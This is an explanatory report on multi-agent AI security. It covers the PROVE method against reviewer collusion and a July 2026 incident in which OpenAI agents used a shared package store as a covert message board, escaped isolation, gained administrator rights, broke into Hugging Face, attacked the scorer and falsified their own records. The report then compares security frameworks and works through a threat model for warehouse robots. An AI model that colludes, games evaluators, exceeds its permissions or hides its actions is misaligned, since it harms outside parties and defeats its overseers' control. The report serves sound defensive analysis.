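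The game's feedback penalizes the agents for following the rule. A reviewer earns 10 points if its verdict matches whether the work was correct. Since the work is correct 87% of the time, accepting blindly earns 8.7 points on average, while following the rule earns 1.3. In response, the agents write themselves notes that relax the rule and begin to accept. Luo and colleagues call it collusion when both agents accept without the logs, even if neither intends to collude.

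A penalty for accepting bad work is hard to set. Suppose a correct verdict earns 1 point and a wrong one costs 1, with an extra penalty $\lambda$ for accepting bad work. If the work is correct with probability $p$, accepting blindly still pays unless

$$\lambda > \frac{4p-2}{1-p}$$

The penalty has to be larger when the agents are better at their tasks. It has to exceed about 11 at $p = 0.87$ and 196 at $p = 0.99$.

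PROVE avoids this by basing the training reward on the evidence:

| | Accept | Reject |
|---|---|---|
| Complete log received, verdict correct | +1 | +1 |
| Complete log received, verdict wrong | −1 | −1 |
| No complete log | −1 | 0 |

When the log is missing, rejecting is now the better choice, however reliable the other agent is. Rejecting everything isn't the best policy, because a correct verdict based on a log earns more reward. A simple program checks whether the log arrived. One network plays both agents, and each message, verdict and private note gets credit for the outcome it affects.

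The same network also does the tasks, so the method rewards it separately for getting them right. After four rounds of training, a version without this reward solved 80.8% of its tasks, compared with 86.7% for the full method.

Luo and colleagues trained Qwen3.6-27B on 192 games of six episodes each and tested it on ten new ten-episode sequences. The share of episodes with collusion fell from 65.0% to 1.0%, while task success hardly changed, from 87.0% to 86.5%. When paired with an untrained partner, the trained agent accepted work without the log in 8.5% of its verdicts, compared with 72.5% for an untrained reviewer. When the agents could send complete logs, the trained agent accepted verified work as often as before training. In that setting it still accepted work without a complete log in 33.0% of verdicts, down from 47.5%, though in many of these cases most or all of the log had arrived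 in a slightly different form.

The method also did better than ten untrained models, whose collusion rates ranged from 14% to 85%. That comparison is weak evidence about the models themselves, because only the PROVE agent had trained on this game. All the experiments used one type of game and two agents.

PROVE also needs a check that the agents can't influence. Luo and colleagues suggest that the same approach could train agents to approve code only after it passes its tests. If agents could exploit the evaluator, this training would teach reviewers to accept the cheats that Hu and colleagues studied, so the tests would have to be secure first.

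## OpenAI's agents and the July 2026 intrusion at Hugging Face

Cheating spread in the coding experiments because the researchers let agents see one another's work, but at OpenAI it spread among agents that the company had tried to keep apart. In July 2026, agents taking a cybersecurity test left their isolated environment and broke into outside systems, including those of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

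OpenAI published a technical report on the incident on 26 August, with a timeline that starts in April. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), published the same day, covers 7 to 13 July in more detail. Wijk and Cotra work at METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and Greenblatt works at Redwood Research, an AI safety nonprofit.

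### From the first note to the intrusion

OpenAI ran each agent in its own computing environment and restricted the agents' internet access. The agents still had to install software, so the company gave them a shared package store. On 8 May, an agent in a training run got a spreadsheet task that depended on online files it couldn't reach. While trying to reach them, it left a file in the store. Four days later, another agent used the store to leave a message.

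| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 12 May | An agent in a training run leaves a note asking others for a missing file |
| 13 May | Other agents find such notes and start leaving their own |
| 26 May | Agents reach the internet, partly with information from the notes; around this time, an OpenAI team notices an agent using the message board and some forbidden internet access |
| 26 June | Agents in a cybersecurity evaluation gain administrator rights over the store |
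| 27 June | A monitoring tool raises an alert; staff trace it to the evaluation and see that agents are using the store as a message board, but advise that the run needn't stop |
| 4–5 July | The agents' activity crashes the store; staff discover the administrator access and take the store offline |
| 7 July | Cybersecurity evaluations resume with a rebuilt store |
| 8 July | Agents start a new message board and reach the internet again |
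| 11–13 July | Agents break into Hugging Face |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the intrusion |
| 19–20 July | An alert about agents inside OpenAI's own research systems leads staff to the connection with Hugging Face |
| 21 July | OpenAI discloses its agents' role |

OpenAI therefore had at least three chances to act before the intrusion: in late May, on 27 June and on 5 July. After the crash, staff removed the password the agents had shared and blocked the weaknesses they had found. But agents could still leave traces in the rebuilt store that others could read, and the leaders responsible for incident response didn't yet understand that agents were coordinating.

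OpenAI says its current monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the intrusion. This is plausible because the agents discussed their plans openly in their written reasoning. But an alert reached staff on 27 June and they let the run continue, so faster detection alone might not have been enough.

### How separate runs became a group

If the runs had been truly separate, each agent would have faced a problem of its own. Let $s_i$ be the state of agent $i$'s environment and $a_i$ its action. The probability of the next states is then a product with one term per agent:

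$$T(s' \mid s, a) = \prod_i T_i(s_i' \mid s_i, a_i)$$

The store added something that every agent could read and change. Call its contents $m$:

$$T(s', m' \mid s, m, a) = M(m' \mid m, a_1, \dots, a_n)\,\prod_i T_i(s_i' \mid s_i, a_i, m)$$

Here $M$ gives the probability of the store's next contents. Each agent's outcomes now depend on what the others have written to the store, so the separate problems have become a single Markov game that nobody designed.

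The store also let agents pass information to agents that started later. The agent that created the main message board in July had concluded that its task was impossible, and asked for ideas. About ten hours later, a new agent arrived with the same task and a much larger budget, and the board's creator gave it its notes. The new agent became a coordinator and sent about a tenth of all work assignments on the board while it was active. Of 30 randomly chosen agents, nine had received assignments that traced back to this coordinator.

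OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents. By 13 July, about 1,200 of them had used the board, posting more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 had taken part in the attack on Hugging Face. About 95% of the attacking agents ran on an internal research model and the rest on GPT-5.6 Sol, which is also available to customers. Of 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours before the attack began, more than 90% soon joined in.

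The agents also developed conventions for working together, such as personal mailboxes and a way to veto one another's plans. After one agent accidentally posted under another's name, some began signing their messages cryptographically. At least 19 agents published keys, and they sent 429 signed messages. These conventions didn't always work. One agent acted on a signed message without checking the signature, and another gave its peers about 40 seconds to veto a risky plan before going ahead.

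Wijk and colleagues think the group did things that a single agent of similar ability probably couldn't have done, even with much more time. Some agents ran experiments that were likely to ruin their own task, so that other agents could learn from the results. But the investigators found it hard to tell how much of the coordination was useful, and the group hadn't reached its main goal by 13 July.

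### Impossible tasks and an imagined check

In the evaluation, ExploitGym, an agent receives a program with a known flaw and must use that flaw to retrieve a hidden piece of data. According to Wijk and colleagues, ExploitGym's creators estimate that 30% to 40% of the target programs can't be exploited in the intended way. OpenAI found that no model had ever produced a correct answer for 198 of the 898 tasks, or 22%.

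These 198 tasks made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board. An unsolved task was therefore about 47 times as likely to come up as one of the other 700:

$$\frac{0.93/198}{0.07/700} \approx 47$$

The agents' persistence also mattered. OpenAI had trained the research model to keep working on hard problems and gave some agents far larger reasoning budgets than customers can get. Agents that could work longer were more likely to end up on the board.

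The two reports differ on what the agents wanted from Hugging Face. In July, OpenAI said they were after secret information that would let them cheat, according to The Korea Times' *What to know about AI hacking blamed on rogue OpenAI models* (2026). OpenAI's August report still describes the agents as looking for solutions to their tasks. But Wijk and colleagues found that within hours of starting the board, agents had worked out how to produce the expected answer for any task. The agents believed the automatic scorer would also check how they had obtained the answer, so they attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked and how to fool it.

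There is evidence for both motives. The investigators had a language model label the reasoning of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. It labeled 97 as wanting information about the scorer or access to it, and 89 as wanting solutions or records of earlier attempts. By its labels, the scorer was the main motive for about 60 agents, and solutions or records were for about 30. The investigators didn't have time to check these labels closely. The motives may also overlap, because an agent might want records of earlier attempts to learn how the scorer had judged them.

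As far as the investigators could tell, OpenAI's scorer made no such check, so the agents could have passed by submitting the answers they already had. They did much more damage trying to satisfy a stricter scorer than they would have done by cheating the actual one. This complicates the case for strict evaluators, because a persistent agent with an impossible task may attack the evaluator. Removing impossible tasks, or rewarding agents for reporting them, might work better, though neither report includes a test of this.

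Some agents also tried to falsify the records of their actions. About 7% of the transcripts the investigators examined contained altered passages, all of them small tests. The agents' reasoning about these alterations concerned the automatic scorer and almost never people.

Many agents recognised that the attack was outside their task. One wrote, "task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." Another refused to take part. A search of all the transcripts found at most six agents that considered alerting a human, and none of them did.

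Hannes Cools, a social scientist at the University of Amsterdam, told The Korea Times that people had chosen to switch off safeguards and that the agents had followed their instructions. He is right about the safeguards, since OpenAI had disabled some of them to measure the models' full abilities. But the agents' instructions were to use only the intended flaw in each target, so they don't explain an attack on another company.

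### What training may have contributed

OpenAI reviewed the agents' written reasoning from earlier training runs and found that cheating had increased over the runs that led to the research model. In one of those runs, agents also increasingly probed the systems around them. The overall rate of unauthorised communication in that run stayed roughly flat, but serious cases, such as sharing data with other agents, rose sharply.

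Training had rewarded some of this behaviour. In one task, an agent had to set the time shown on a social media post but could not do so through its interface. It took control of the machine it was running on, changed the time and received a positive reward. OpenAI also trains its models to divide work among several agents with an official tool. The company believes the models carried this habit over to places where they had no permission to communicate.

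OpenAI concludes that training reinforced the use of improvised channels and probably made the July message board a more obvious idea. The agents that started it had trained while the earlier board and the unintended internet access existed. They began the new one within about a day of the evaluations resuming. The rebuild had erased the old messages, so the agents can't have got the idea by reading them during the evaluation.

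This doesn't prove that training caused the behaviour. An agent capable enough to notice traces of others in the store might think of leaving a message without having done so before. The founder's reasoning suggests that it worked out the method by experiment. The rising trends could also partly reflect growing ability. To separate these explanations, OpenAI would need to train a comparable model without access to a shared store, then give both models impossible tasks. Neither report describes such an experiment, and even OpenAI's own researchers can no longer access the research model.

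### Was this multi-agent reinforcement learning?

The case against counting the intrusion as multi-agent reinforcement learning is that OpenAI didn't set out to train these agents as a team on a common problem. Each had its own task and its own reward. The July runs were also evaluations, which don't change the models' networks, so the agents learned from what they read rather than from reward. In this respect the intrusion resembles the chains of coding agents that copied cheats from one another.

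On the other hand, a Markov game needs only a shared environment and a reward for each agent, so one can arise without anyone planning it. The first notes appeared in May during training, when rewards were still changing the network. If a note helped an agent pass its task, training could strengthen the habit of reading and writing notes. Because the agents in a run were copies of one model, every later copy would inherit that habit.

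The training runs with message boards therefore fit the definition, even though OpenAI created the game by accident. The July intrusion is better described as group behaviour by agents already trained with reinforcement learning. The difference matters little for testing such agents, because a test with a single agent would have missed the coordination in either case.

### The training pause and OpenAI's changes

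On 25 July, OpenAI stopped all training and use of the research model. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) also describes a two-week pause in reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for release. The company kept its largest planned run on hold for longer and restarted it on 28 August, according to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026).

The incident was only one reason for the pause. OpenAI also had early evidence that Astra, an upcoming model not involved in the intrusion, could find and exploit unknown flaws in well-protected systems. Forlini (2026) reported in *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* that the company told reporters its new safeguards were "not a direct reaction to Hugging Face specifically".

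OpenAI is changing four things:

- **Infrastructure.** High-risk code must run in isolated virtual machines behind two independent layers of network controls. OpenAI is also isolating, restricting or replacing the services that agents share.
- **Monitoring.** Automated systems check agents' reasoning and actions, and aim to raise an alert within 30 minutes of detecting a problem. After the most serious alerts, staff have another 30 minutes to show that it was a false alarm, and otherwise they are expected to pause the activity.
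- **Training.** OpenAI is making wider use of reward models that discourage unsafe behaviour, and setting thresholds for intervening in a run. It is also expanding training with several agents, to make them more resistant to messages from unverified channels.
- **Incident response.** A new protocol will list behaviours that staff must escalate, including unauthorised coordination between runs, and specify who can stop an experiment.

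The infrastructure changes address the mechanism most directly, because separate runs can't become a group without a channel between them. The new protocol addresses what went wrong on 27 June, when staff saw the message board and let the evaluation continue. OpenAI estimates that monitoring adds about 20% to the computing needed to run the models it covers.

There is less evidence that the changes to training will work. OpenAI built a test from the hardest ExploitGym tasks, with tempting targets in the surrounding systems. GPT-5.6 Sol attacked those targets in 56% of tests when run without its production safeguards, and Astra never did. This is a clear improvement on a known problem, but the Go experiments showed that such an improvement can be weak evidence about how a system will handle the next one. OpenAI describes the test as a measure of whether a model attacks nearby systems, so it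 doesn't show whether thousands of copies would cooperate.

OpenAI also found that giving agents the instructions and software from its products can make them more than 100 times less likely to compromise infrastructure during ExploitGym. A few agents in a run of tens of thousands might still do it, and a single agent was enough to start the main message board.

METR later reported that two researchers had spent three weeks stress-testing OpenAI's internal monitoring and found new vulnerabilities.

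### The dispute over the outside inquiry

OpenAI allowed the three outside researchers to answer seven agreed questions. They worked at its offices for six days in total and couldn't run the research model. The company could remove any non-public information from their report. The agreement also excluded OpenAI's response, the break-in to its own systems after 13 July and how training had produced the behaviour.

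The agreement with OpenAI was much narrower than the inquiry METR had wanted. Soon after OpenAI's first disclosure, METR proposed that such inquiries should also examine whether the behaviour was part of a wider pattern and whether the agents would do worse things in other circumstances (The Decoder, *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations*). The agreement covered neither question.

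Wijk and colleagues acknowledge another weakness, which is that they relied on AI agents to read about 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of tokens long. These readers mostly used GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack. Wijk told The Indian Express that the AI analysis was "very credulous" about the reasoning of the agents under investigation (*After OpenAI’s bots went rogue, watchdogs were kept on a short leash*). The investigators found no sign that the AI readers had lied to them, but they weren't confident that they would have noticed.

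The researchers' access improved over time. Their first visit was meant to be the only one, but OpenAI invited them back twice and gave them more data. After the second visit, they had transcripts for only about 30% of the activity related to the attack. By the end, they had data covering more than 90% of what the agents did on the message board, and they discovered the falsified records only then. They say the report notes anything OpenAI removed that was important to their conclusions. They also acknowledge that they made some decisions about wording and redactions partly to avoid discouraging companies from inviting investigators in future.

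The scale of the incident is fairly well established because the investigators could count the messages and trace nearly all of a random sample to the agents that wrote them. The agents' motives are less certain because conclusions about them rely on the AI analysis. The public has only OpenAI's own account of the role of training and the quality of the company's response.

Critics objected to these terms and to how OpenAI had handled the incident. *The report into OpenAI’s escaping models reveals a deeper problem* (Jackson and Ford, 2026) called the limits of the investigation "terrifying" and criticised the company for missing warnings since late May. *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026) noted that OpenAI's report doesn't include the exact instructions it gave the agents. Suhas Subramanyam, a Democratic member of the US House of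 Representatives, told The Indian Express that companies should have to report such incidents. Reporting is still voluntary.

In November, OpenAI announced assessments of its models and safeguards by four outside organisations: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) objected that OpenAI would still control much of what the assessors could see. For example, OpenAI can withhold information from Apollo on security or intellectual property grounds and choose which staff Apollo speaks to. METR had said in October that outside evaluators should ideally have about the same access to code and infrastructure as an employee studying similar questions. OpenAI acknowledged that METR's new assessment would be narrower than METR had proposed.

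## What security guidance recommends, compared with the experiments

OpenAI's changes after the Hugging Face intrusion largely match advice that governments had already published. *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (ASD, 2026) recommends isolating agents, monitoring their reasoning and preparing to contain a compromised one. The Australian Signals Directorate (ASD) wrote it with CISA and the NSA in the United States and the national cybersecurity centres of Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom. The NSA announced it on 30 April (NSA, 2026), twelve days before an OpenAI agent left the first note for others to find.

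Most of this guidance covers language-model agents that an organisation has already deployed. The experiments help show how far its recommendations also protect agents that learn together.

### The main documents

NIST published the taxonomy by Vassilev and colleagues in March 2025 as voluntary guidance for anyone who builds or manages AI systems. It describes attacks and defences for predictive AI, such as image classifiers, and for generative AI, such as chatbots. A reinforcement learning agent, which learns to act by trial and error, doesn't fit neatly into either group. The taxonomy defines reinforcement learning in a single clause, and its two-paragraph section on agents covers programs that repeatedly prompt a generative model.

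Its advice on testing applies to any learning system, though. Vassilev and colleagues say that anyone who proposes a defence should also try to break it, because many defences look strong until someone designs an attack against them. They cite one study whose attacks got past ten methods for detecting altered inputs, and another whose attacks defeated 13 defences.

OWASP, a nonprofit that works on software security, released its *Multi-Agentic system Threat Modeling Guide v1.0* in April 2025. The guide applies OWASP's list of threats from AI agents to systems with several agents. MAESTRO's *Overview*, part of a playbook that others derived from the guide, describes the method, in which an analyst goes through the system layer by layer and then looks for threats that cross layers. *Case Studies*, from the same playbook, describes the worked cases, which include an expense-processing agent,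 as plausible scenarios rather than real incidents. They therefore can't show how common a threat is.

Krawiecka and Schroeder de Witt (2025), in *Extending the OWASP Multi-Agentic System Threat Modeling Guide*, propose 17 additions. By their count, the OWASP guide leaves out ten of these threats and covers seven only in part. Several match failures in the experiments:

- "Metric overfitting" is reward hacking under another name, as when coding agents cheat their tests.
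- "Emergent collusion" includes a reviewer that always accepts a colleague's work to keep success rates high, much as the reviewers did before PROVE training.
- "Emergent covert coordination" covers agents that develop their own signals to get past a filter. OpenAI's agents coordinated without permission too, but mostly in plain language.

The proposal is mainly about language models, but it borrows tests from multi-agent reinforcement learning, including the StarCraft benchmark.

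ASD's guidance is the most practical of these documents. It is for governments, operators of critical infrastructure and industry, and it covers design, development, deployment and operation. It focuses on language-model agents and advises organisations to use them only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks. Only one list of four recommendations deals directly with training. ASD also recommends "multi-agent red teaming", in which testers attack a whole group of agents, but doesn't explain how to do it. The experiments suggest freezing the team's policies and training an attacker against the team.

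The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) has a broader scope. It divides failures into miscoordination, conflict and collusion, and lists seven factors that make them more likely. It mainly describes risks and research problems, so it offers operators few specific controls.

### What a comparison of 16 frameworks found

In March 2026, *Security Considerations for Multi-agent Systems* compared 16 security frameworks, including the NIST taxonomy and OWASP's work on agents. A team at Crew Scaler, a US organisation, wrote an 86-chapter technical description of multi-agent systems, then had a generative model suggest threats and explain how each differed from the risks of a single model. A professional with an NVIDIA certification in such systems reviewed the resulting list of about 1,700 candidates, and the final list had 193 main threats in nine categories.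 The team scored every framework against every threat on a three-point scale.

OWASP's initiative on agents scored highest overall, at 65.3%. A toolkit from the US Defense Department's Chief Digital and AI Office did best on development and operation. The frameworks scored lowest on non-determinism (the same request can lead to different actions), with an average of 1.231, and second lowest on data leakage, with an average of 1.340. Five threats were not covered by any framework.

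The study also concludes that no framework covers a majority of any category, which seems to contradict the 65.3%. The two fit together if the scale runs from 1 to 3 and the percentage is the average score divided by 3. In that case, a framework that addressed nothing would still get 33%. Converting the scores so that 1 becomes 0% and 3 becomes 100% gives a clearer picture:

$$\frac{1.96-1}{2} = 48\%, \qquad \frac{1.231-1}{2} \approx 12\%$$

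The first figure is for the OWASP initiative and the second is the average for non-determinism. On this reading, even the best framework covers slightly less than half of the list.

The list focuses mainly on business software. Many of its threats concern approval screens, tool permissions and computing costs, so a high score is little evidence of how well a framework deals with adversarial policies or self-play. A framework can also score well by recommending controls that don't work, because the scores measure only whether it addresses each threat.

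### Which control meets which threat

Seven recommendations come up repeatedly in advice on securing agents. The ratings in this table are a judgement based on the experiments with learning agents and on the OpenAI incident:

| Control | Main threats | Strength of the evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Robust rewards | Loopholes, cheating that spreads | Good for known loopholes, weak for new ones |
| Adversarial training | Hostile opponents and teammates, false readings and messages | Good for attacks used in training, weak for new ones |
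| Authenticated messages | Impersonation, altered or repeated messages | Strong against outsiders, none against members that lie |
| Environment integrity checks | Poisoned data, simulators and policies | Strong against later tampering, weak against a dishonest supplier |
| Least privilege and isolation | One compromise spreading, unplanned channels | Clear mechanism and one large incident, but no controlled test |
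| Monitoring | Any failure that leaves visible signs | Mixed |
| Staged deployment with rollback | Failures that testing missed | No direct test |

### Rewards and adversarial training

ASD recommends reward modelling and adversarial testing to detect "specification gaming", its term for reward hacking. In its example, an agent meant to maximise a system's uptime disables security updates to avoid restarts. If each update takes the system down for five minutes, the agent gains five minutes of reward by skipping it. A designer could subtract more than five minutes of reward for every update the agent skips. But the agent might then get more reward by not checking for updates, so the list of required updates has to come from a source the agent can't influence.

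A real case followed in August 2026. ASD (2026) described an AI assistant that changed a gym's booking system to reserve classes earlier than the rules allowed. It also removed another customer from a waiting list and couldn't undo the removal. ASD presented the incident as an example of the goal misalignment its guidance warns about.

ASD also advises developers to build security constraints into training alongside performance goals. This is sensible, but the mathematics experiments with averaged and gated rewards showed that how developers combine the two matters a great deal.

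Vassilev and colleagues name adversarial training, randomised smoothing and formal verification as the three most promising defences against altered inputs. Formal verification proves mathematically that no input within some range can change a network's output, but it doesn't scale well to large networks. Adversarial training and randomised smoothing tend to make a model less accurate on normal inputs.

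For a team of agents, adversarial training also needs a final test against newly trained attackers, like the ones that kept beating KataGo.

Vassilev and colleagues recommend judging a defence on robustness and normal performance together. The StarCraft team that Peng and colleagues retrained shows why. Its win rate under attack rose from 0% to 80%, but its win rate without an attack fell from 95% to 35%. If attacks occur in a share $q$ of games, retraining pays off on average only when

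$$35(1-q) + 80q > 95(1-q)$$

This requires $q$ to be above about 43%. For a team that rarely faces attacks, this defence would cause more lost games than it prevented. The calculation treats all losses as equally bad, but an operator may accept many small delays to prevent one serious accident.

### Messages and permissions

To authenticate messages, ASD recommends giving every agent its own cryptographic identity, having both ends of a connection prove who they are, and keeping a registry of trusted agents. The system should refuse any key that isn't in the registry.

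ASD also asks for a check that messages are fresh, which a signature doesn't provide. Suppose a robot signs the message "aisle 4 is clear" at 9:00, and an attacker records it and sends it again at 9:20. The signature is still valid, but the receiver can reject the copy if each message also contains a time and a serial number.

The network should also discard unverified messages before they reach an agent. Otherwise, the agent could skip the check, as one of OpenAI's agents did.

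Krawiecka and Schroeder de Witt warn that a filter that rewrites or cleans up messages can remove context the receiver needs. Designers should therefore measure how well the team works with the filter on and no attack under way.

Least privilege means giving each agent only the permissions its task requires. ASD recommends checking permissions at every request, because an approval given at start-up may be out of date by the time an attacker uses it. It also recommends that credentials expire when a job ends and that agents be unable to change their own privileges. Isolation adds barriers between groups of agents, and ASD says isolated agents should not have write access to logs.

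These controls matter even more during reinforcement learning because the agents explore. If each agent has a one-in-a-million chance per step of trying a harmful command, a thousand agents that each take 100,000 steps will try it about 100 times in total. If the command raises the reward, training will make it more common. Designers therefore need to restrict permissions before training starts, not just before deployment.

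The main evidence for isolation is the OpenAI incident. There is no controlled test, but the mechanism is clear enough to justify isolation.

### Checks on data, simulators and policies

Integrity checks mean verifying the checksum of every dataset, simulator and policy file before each run. ASD extends this to running software by asking agents to prove that they are executing the expected, unmodified code. These checks don't help if the original supplier was dishonest, as with the Daze simulator.

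Inspecting the finished policy may not reveal the problem either. Vassilev and colleagues cite a theoretical result showing that an attacker can plant backdoors that no efficient test can find, though nobody has shown that this works in practice.

Another defence limits how much damage poisoned data can do. The designer splits the training data into separate parts, trains one model on each and takes a majority vote. A poisoned record then affects only one model. Suppose 25 models choose between two actions and vote 18 to 7. An attacker must change at least six votes to reverse the decision, which requires poisoning at least six parts of the data.

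Vassilev and colleagues describe this as a certified defence, because the limit follows from the arithmetic of the vote. It suits classifiers better than teams of learning agents. Each model in this example trains on only 4% of the data, but agents that learn from records need examples of many combinations of their teammates' actions. An action also changes what happens next, so one reversed decision can lead the team into situations the data doesn't cover.

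### Monitoring and gradual release

ASD advises operators to monitor agents' internal reasoning, tool use and decisions as well as their outputs, and to use several independent systems that check one another. Independence matters because two monitors that each miss 20% of attacks will together miss only 4% if their errors are unrelated. If both depend on the same camera and the attacker alters its picture, they may miss the same 20%.

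The evidence for monitoring is mixed. BehaviorGuard did well against backdoors, but the detector that Chen and colleagues tested was unreliable. Vassilev and colleagues point out that detection should be difficult in theory, because detecting an altered input is about as hard as classifying it correctly.

Monitoring each agent separately can also miss a failure of the whole group. Krawiecka and Schroeder de Witt describe an attacker who splits a forbidden task among several agents so that each part looks acceptable. A monitor needs to examine the combined result to detect this attack.

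Most monitoring plans also involve people, and ASD recommends that a person approve actions that are costly or hard to reverse. But *Security Considerations for Multi-agent Systems* warns that a workflow with five agents can turn one decision into five approval requests, which can lead reviewers to approve everything. It also describes systems that go ahead automatically if nobody answers in time. An attacker could send a dangerous request on a Friday evening and wait for the time limit to pass.

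ASD suggests that redundant agents could check one another's work. This helps only if the agents make different mistakes, because copies of one policy may all accept the same false reading.

With staged deployment, an operator starts with few agents and narrow permissions, and expands only after the system has worked well for some time. After 300 hours without a failure, the operator can be 95% confident only that the failure rate is below one per 100 hours. If a failure has probability $p$ in each hour, the chance of seeing none in $n$ hours is $(1-p)^n$, which is 5% when $p$ is about $3/n$.

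That figure holds only if conditions stay the same, and they change when more agents join. Two robots form one pair that could collide, four form six pairs, and eight form 28. The count of safe hours should therefore start again at each stage. Safe hours also provide little evidence about an attacker who waits until the full system is running, as Sun and Wang's analysis of hidden traitors implies.

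If something goes wrong, a rollback returns the system to an earlier version that worked. For agents that share information, it must restore their memories and message stores as well as their policies. Even that can fall short. OpenAI's agents, for example, started a new message board after the company erased the old one. A rollback also can't undo what agents have already done outside the system, as the gym incident shows. None of the experiments compared a gradual release with an immediate one, so the case for gradual release rests on general engineering experience.

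### Example: eight warehouse robots

Suppose a company uses eight robots to carry shelves to packing stations in a building where people also work. It trained the robots together in a simulator, then froze their shared policy. Each robot sees only its immediate surroundings and broadcasts its position and the aisle it plans to enter. A central dispatcher assigns the jobs. This example and all its numbers are invented.

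The threat model covers four sources of harm:

- An outsider on the wireless network wants to cause delays or collisions. They can record, block and send messages but don't have any robot's key.
- Someone on the warehouse floor can cover a sensor, move a marker or step into a robot's path.
- A supplier may have tampered with the simulator or the policy before delivery.
- The robots may exploit a flaw in their reward without any attacker.

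The company assumes that nobody can rewire the brakes without being seen, so it has to protect the robots physically too.

The tests should include simple attacks as well as sophisticated ones. Vassilev and colleagues describe a commercial detector of fraudulent web pages that marked 4,600 samples as uncertain. Among these samples, researchers found 100 deliberate attempts to fool the detector, which used simple methods such as cropping and blurring images. Someone attacking a robot may likewise be more likely to put tape over a lens than to make a carefully calculated change to its readings.

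The controls below are in order of priority, starting with those that limit harm whatever its cause, followed by those that deal with particular causes.

| | Control | Test | Condition for stopping |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A speed limit and an emergency brake that the policy can't override | Push a dummy in front of a loaded robot while its policy orders full speed | One failed or late stop halts all the robots |
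| 2 | Network access to the dispatcher only, and no write access to logs | Try to reach other systems and alter a log from a robot's computer | Any successful attempt halts all the robots |
| 3 | A separate key for each robot, with signed, timed and numbered messages | Resend old messages and use a revoked key | The fleet halts if a robot acts on a message its supposed sender never sent |
| 4 | Checksums for the simulator and policy, and a comparison with a second simulator | Change one byte of the policy file, and plant a known fault in a copy of the simulator | A mismatch blocks training or start-up |
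| 5 | Reward only for deliveries that the packing station confirms and that break no safety rule | Train for longer than planned and compare the reward with a stock count | Training stops if reward rises while confirmed deliveries fall |
| 6 | Adversarial training against false readings and one hostile robot | Freeze the policy and train new attackers with a fixed computing budget | The company delays release if an attacker causes a collision |
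| 7 | Ceiling cameras that track the robots independently | Make one robot report a false position | One robot stops if it and the cameras disagree by 0.5 metres for two seconds; all stop if two robots disagree |
| 8 | Release in stages of two, four and eight robots, with a saved earlier version | Practise a full rollback during working hours | A near miss halts the fleet and returns it to the previous stage |

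The first control needs a speed limit that gives the brake enough room. A robot's stopping distance is

$$d = vt + \frac{v^2}{2a}$$

where $v$ is its speed, $t$ the brake's reaction time and $a$ its deceleration. At 1.5 metres per second, with a reaction time of 0.2 seconds and a deceleration of 1.5 metres per second squared, the robot needs $0.3 + 0.75 = 1.05$ metres. At 2 metres per second it needs 1.73 metres. If the safety scanner reliably detects people only within 1.5 metres, the lower speed is safe for a person standing still and the higher one isn't. Someone walking towards the robot would need a larger margin. The calculation holds however badly the policy behaves, as long as the scanner and brake work.

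The robots should also let a message make them slow down or wait, but not enter an aisle that their own scanners show is blocked. This prevents a false "clear" message from overriding a scanner, but a false "blocked" message can still cause a delay, so the dispatcher checks any warning that lasts more than a minute against the cameras.

The company has to complete the fourth, fifth and sixth controls before the robots enter the building, so the table doesn't list the controls in the order of work. It should repeat the sixth control's tests whenever it changes the policy. If the attackers in these tests find no way to cause a collision, the company should record how much computing they used, as in the Go experiments.

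Stopping the robots also carries a risk, because an attacker who can trigger a halt at will can shut down the warehouse. False alarms can cause unnecessary stops too. Suppose a monitor for unusual behaviour catches 90% of attacks and raises a false alarm on 1% of normal shifts, and one shift in 1,000 is under attack. In 1,000 shifts it will raise about 11 alarms, of which only one is likely to be real. An alarm from this monitor alone should therefore slow the robots to walking pace and call a supervisor. The conditions in the table justify a full stop because they are more direct evidence of a fault.

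The company also needs to decide in advance who can stop and restart the robots. One supervisor can order a stop, but restarting requires a second person and a written record of the cause. If nobody answers the request to restart, the robots stay where they are.
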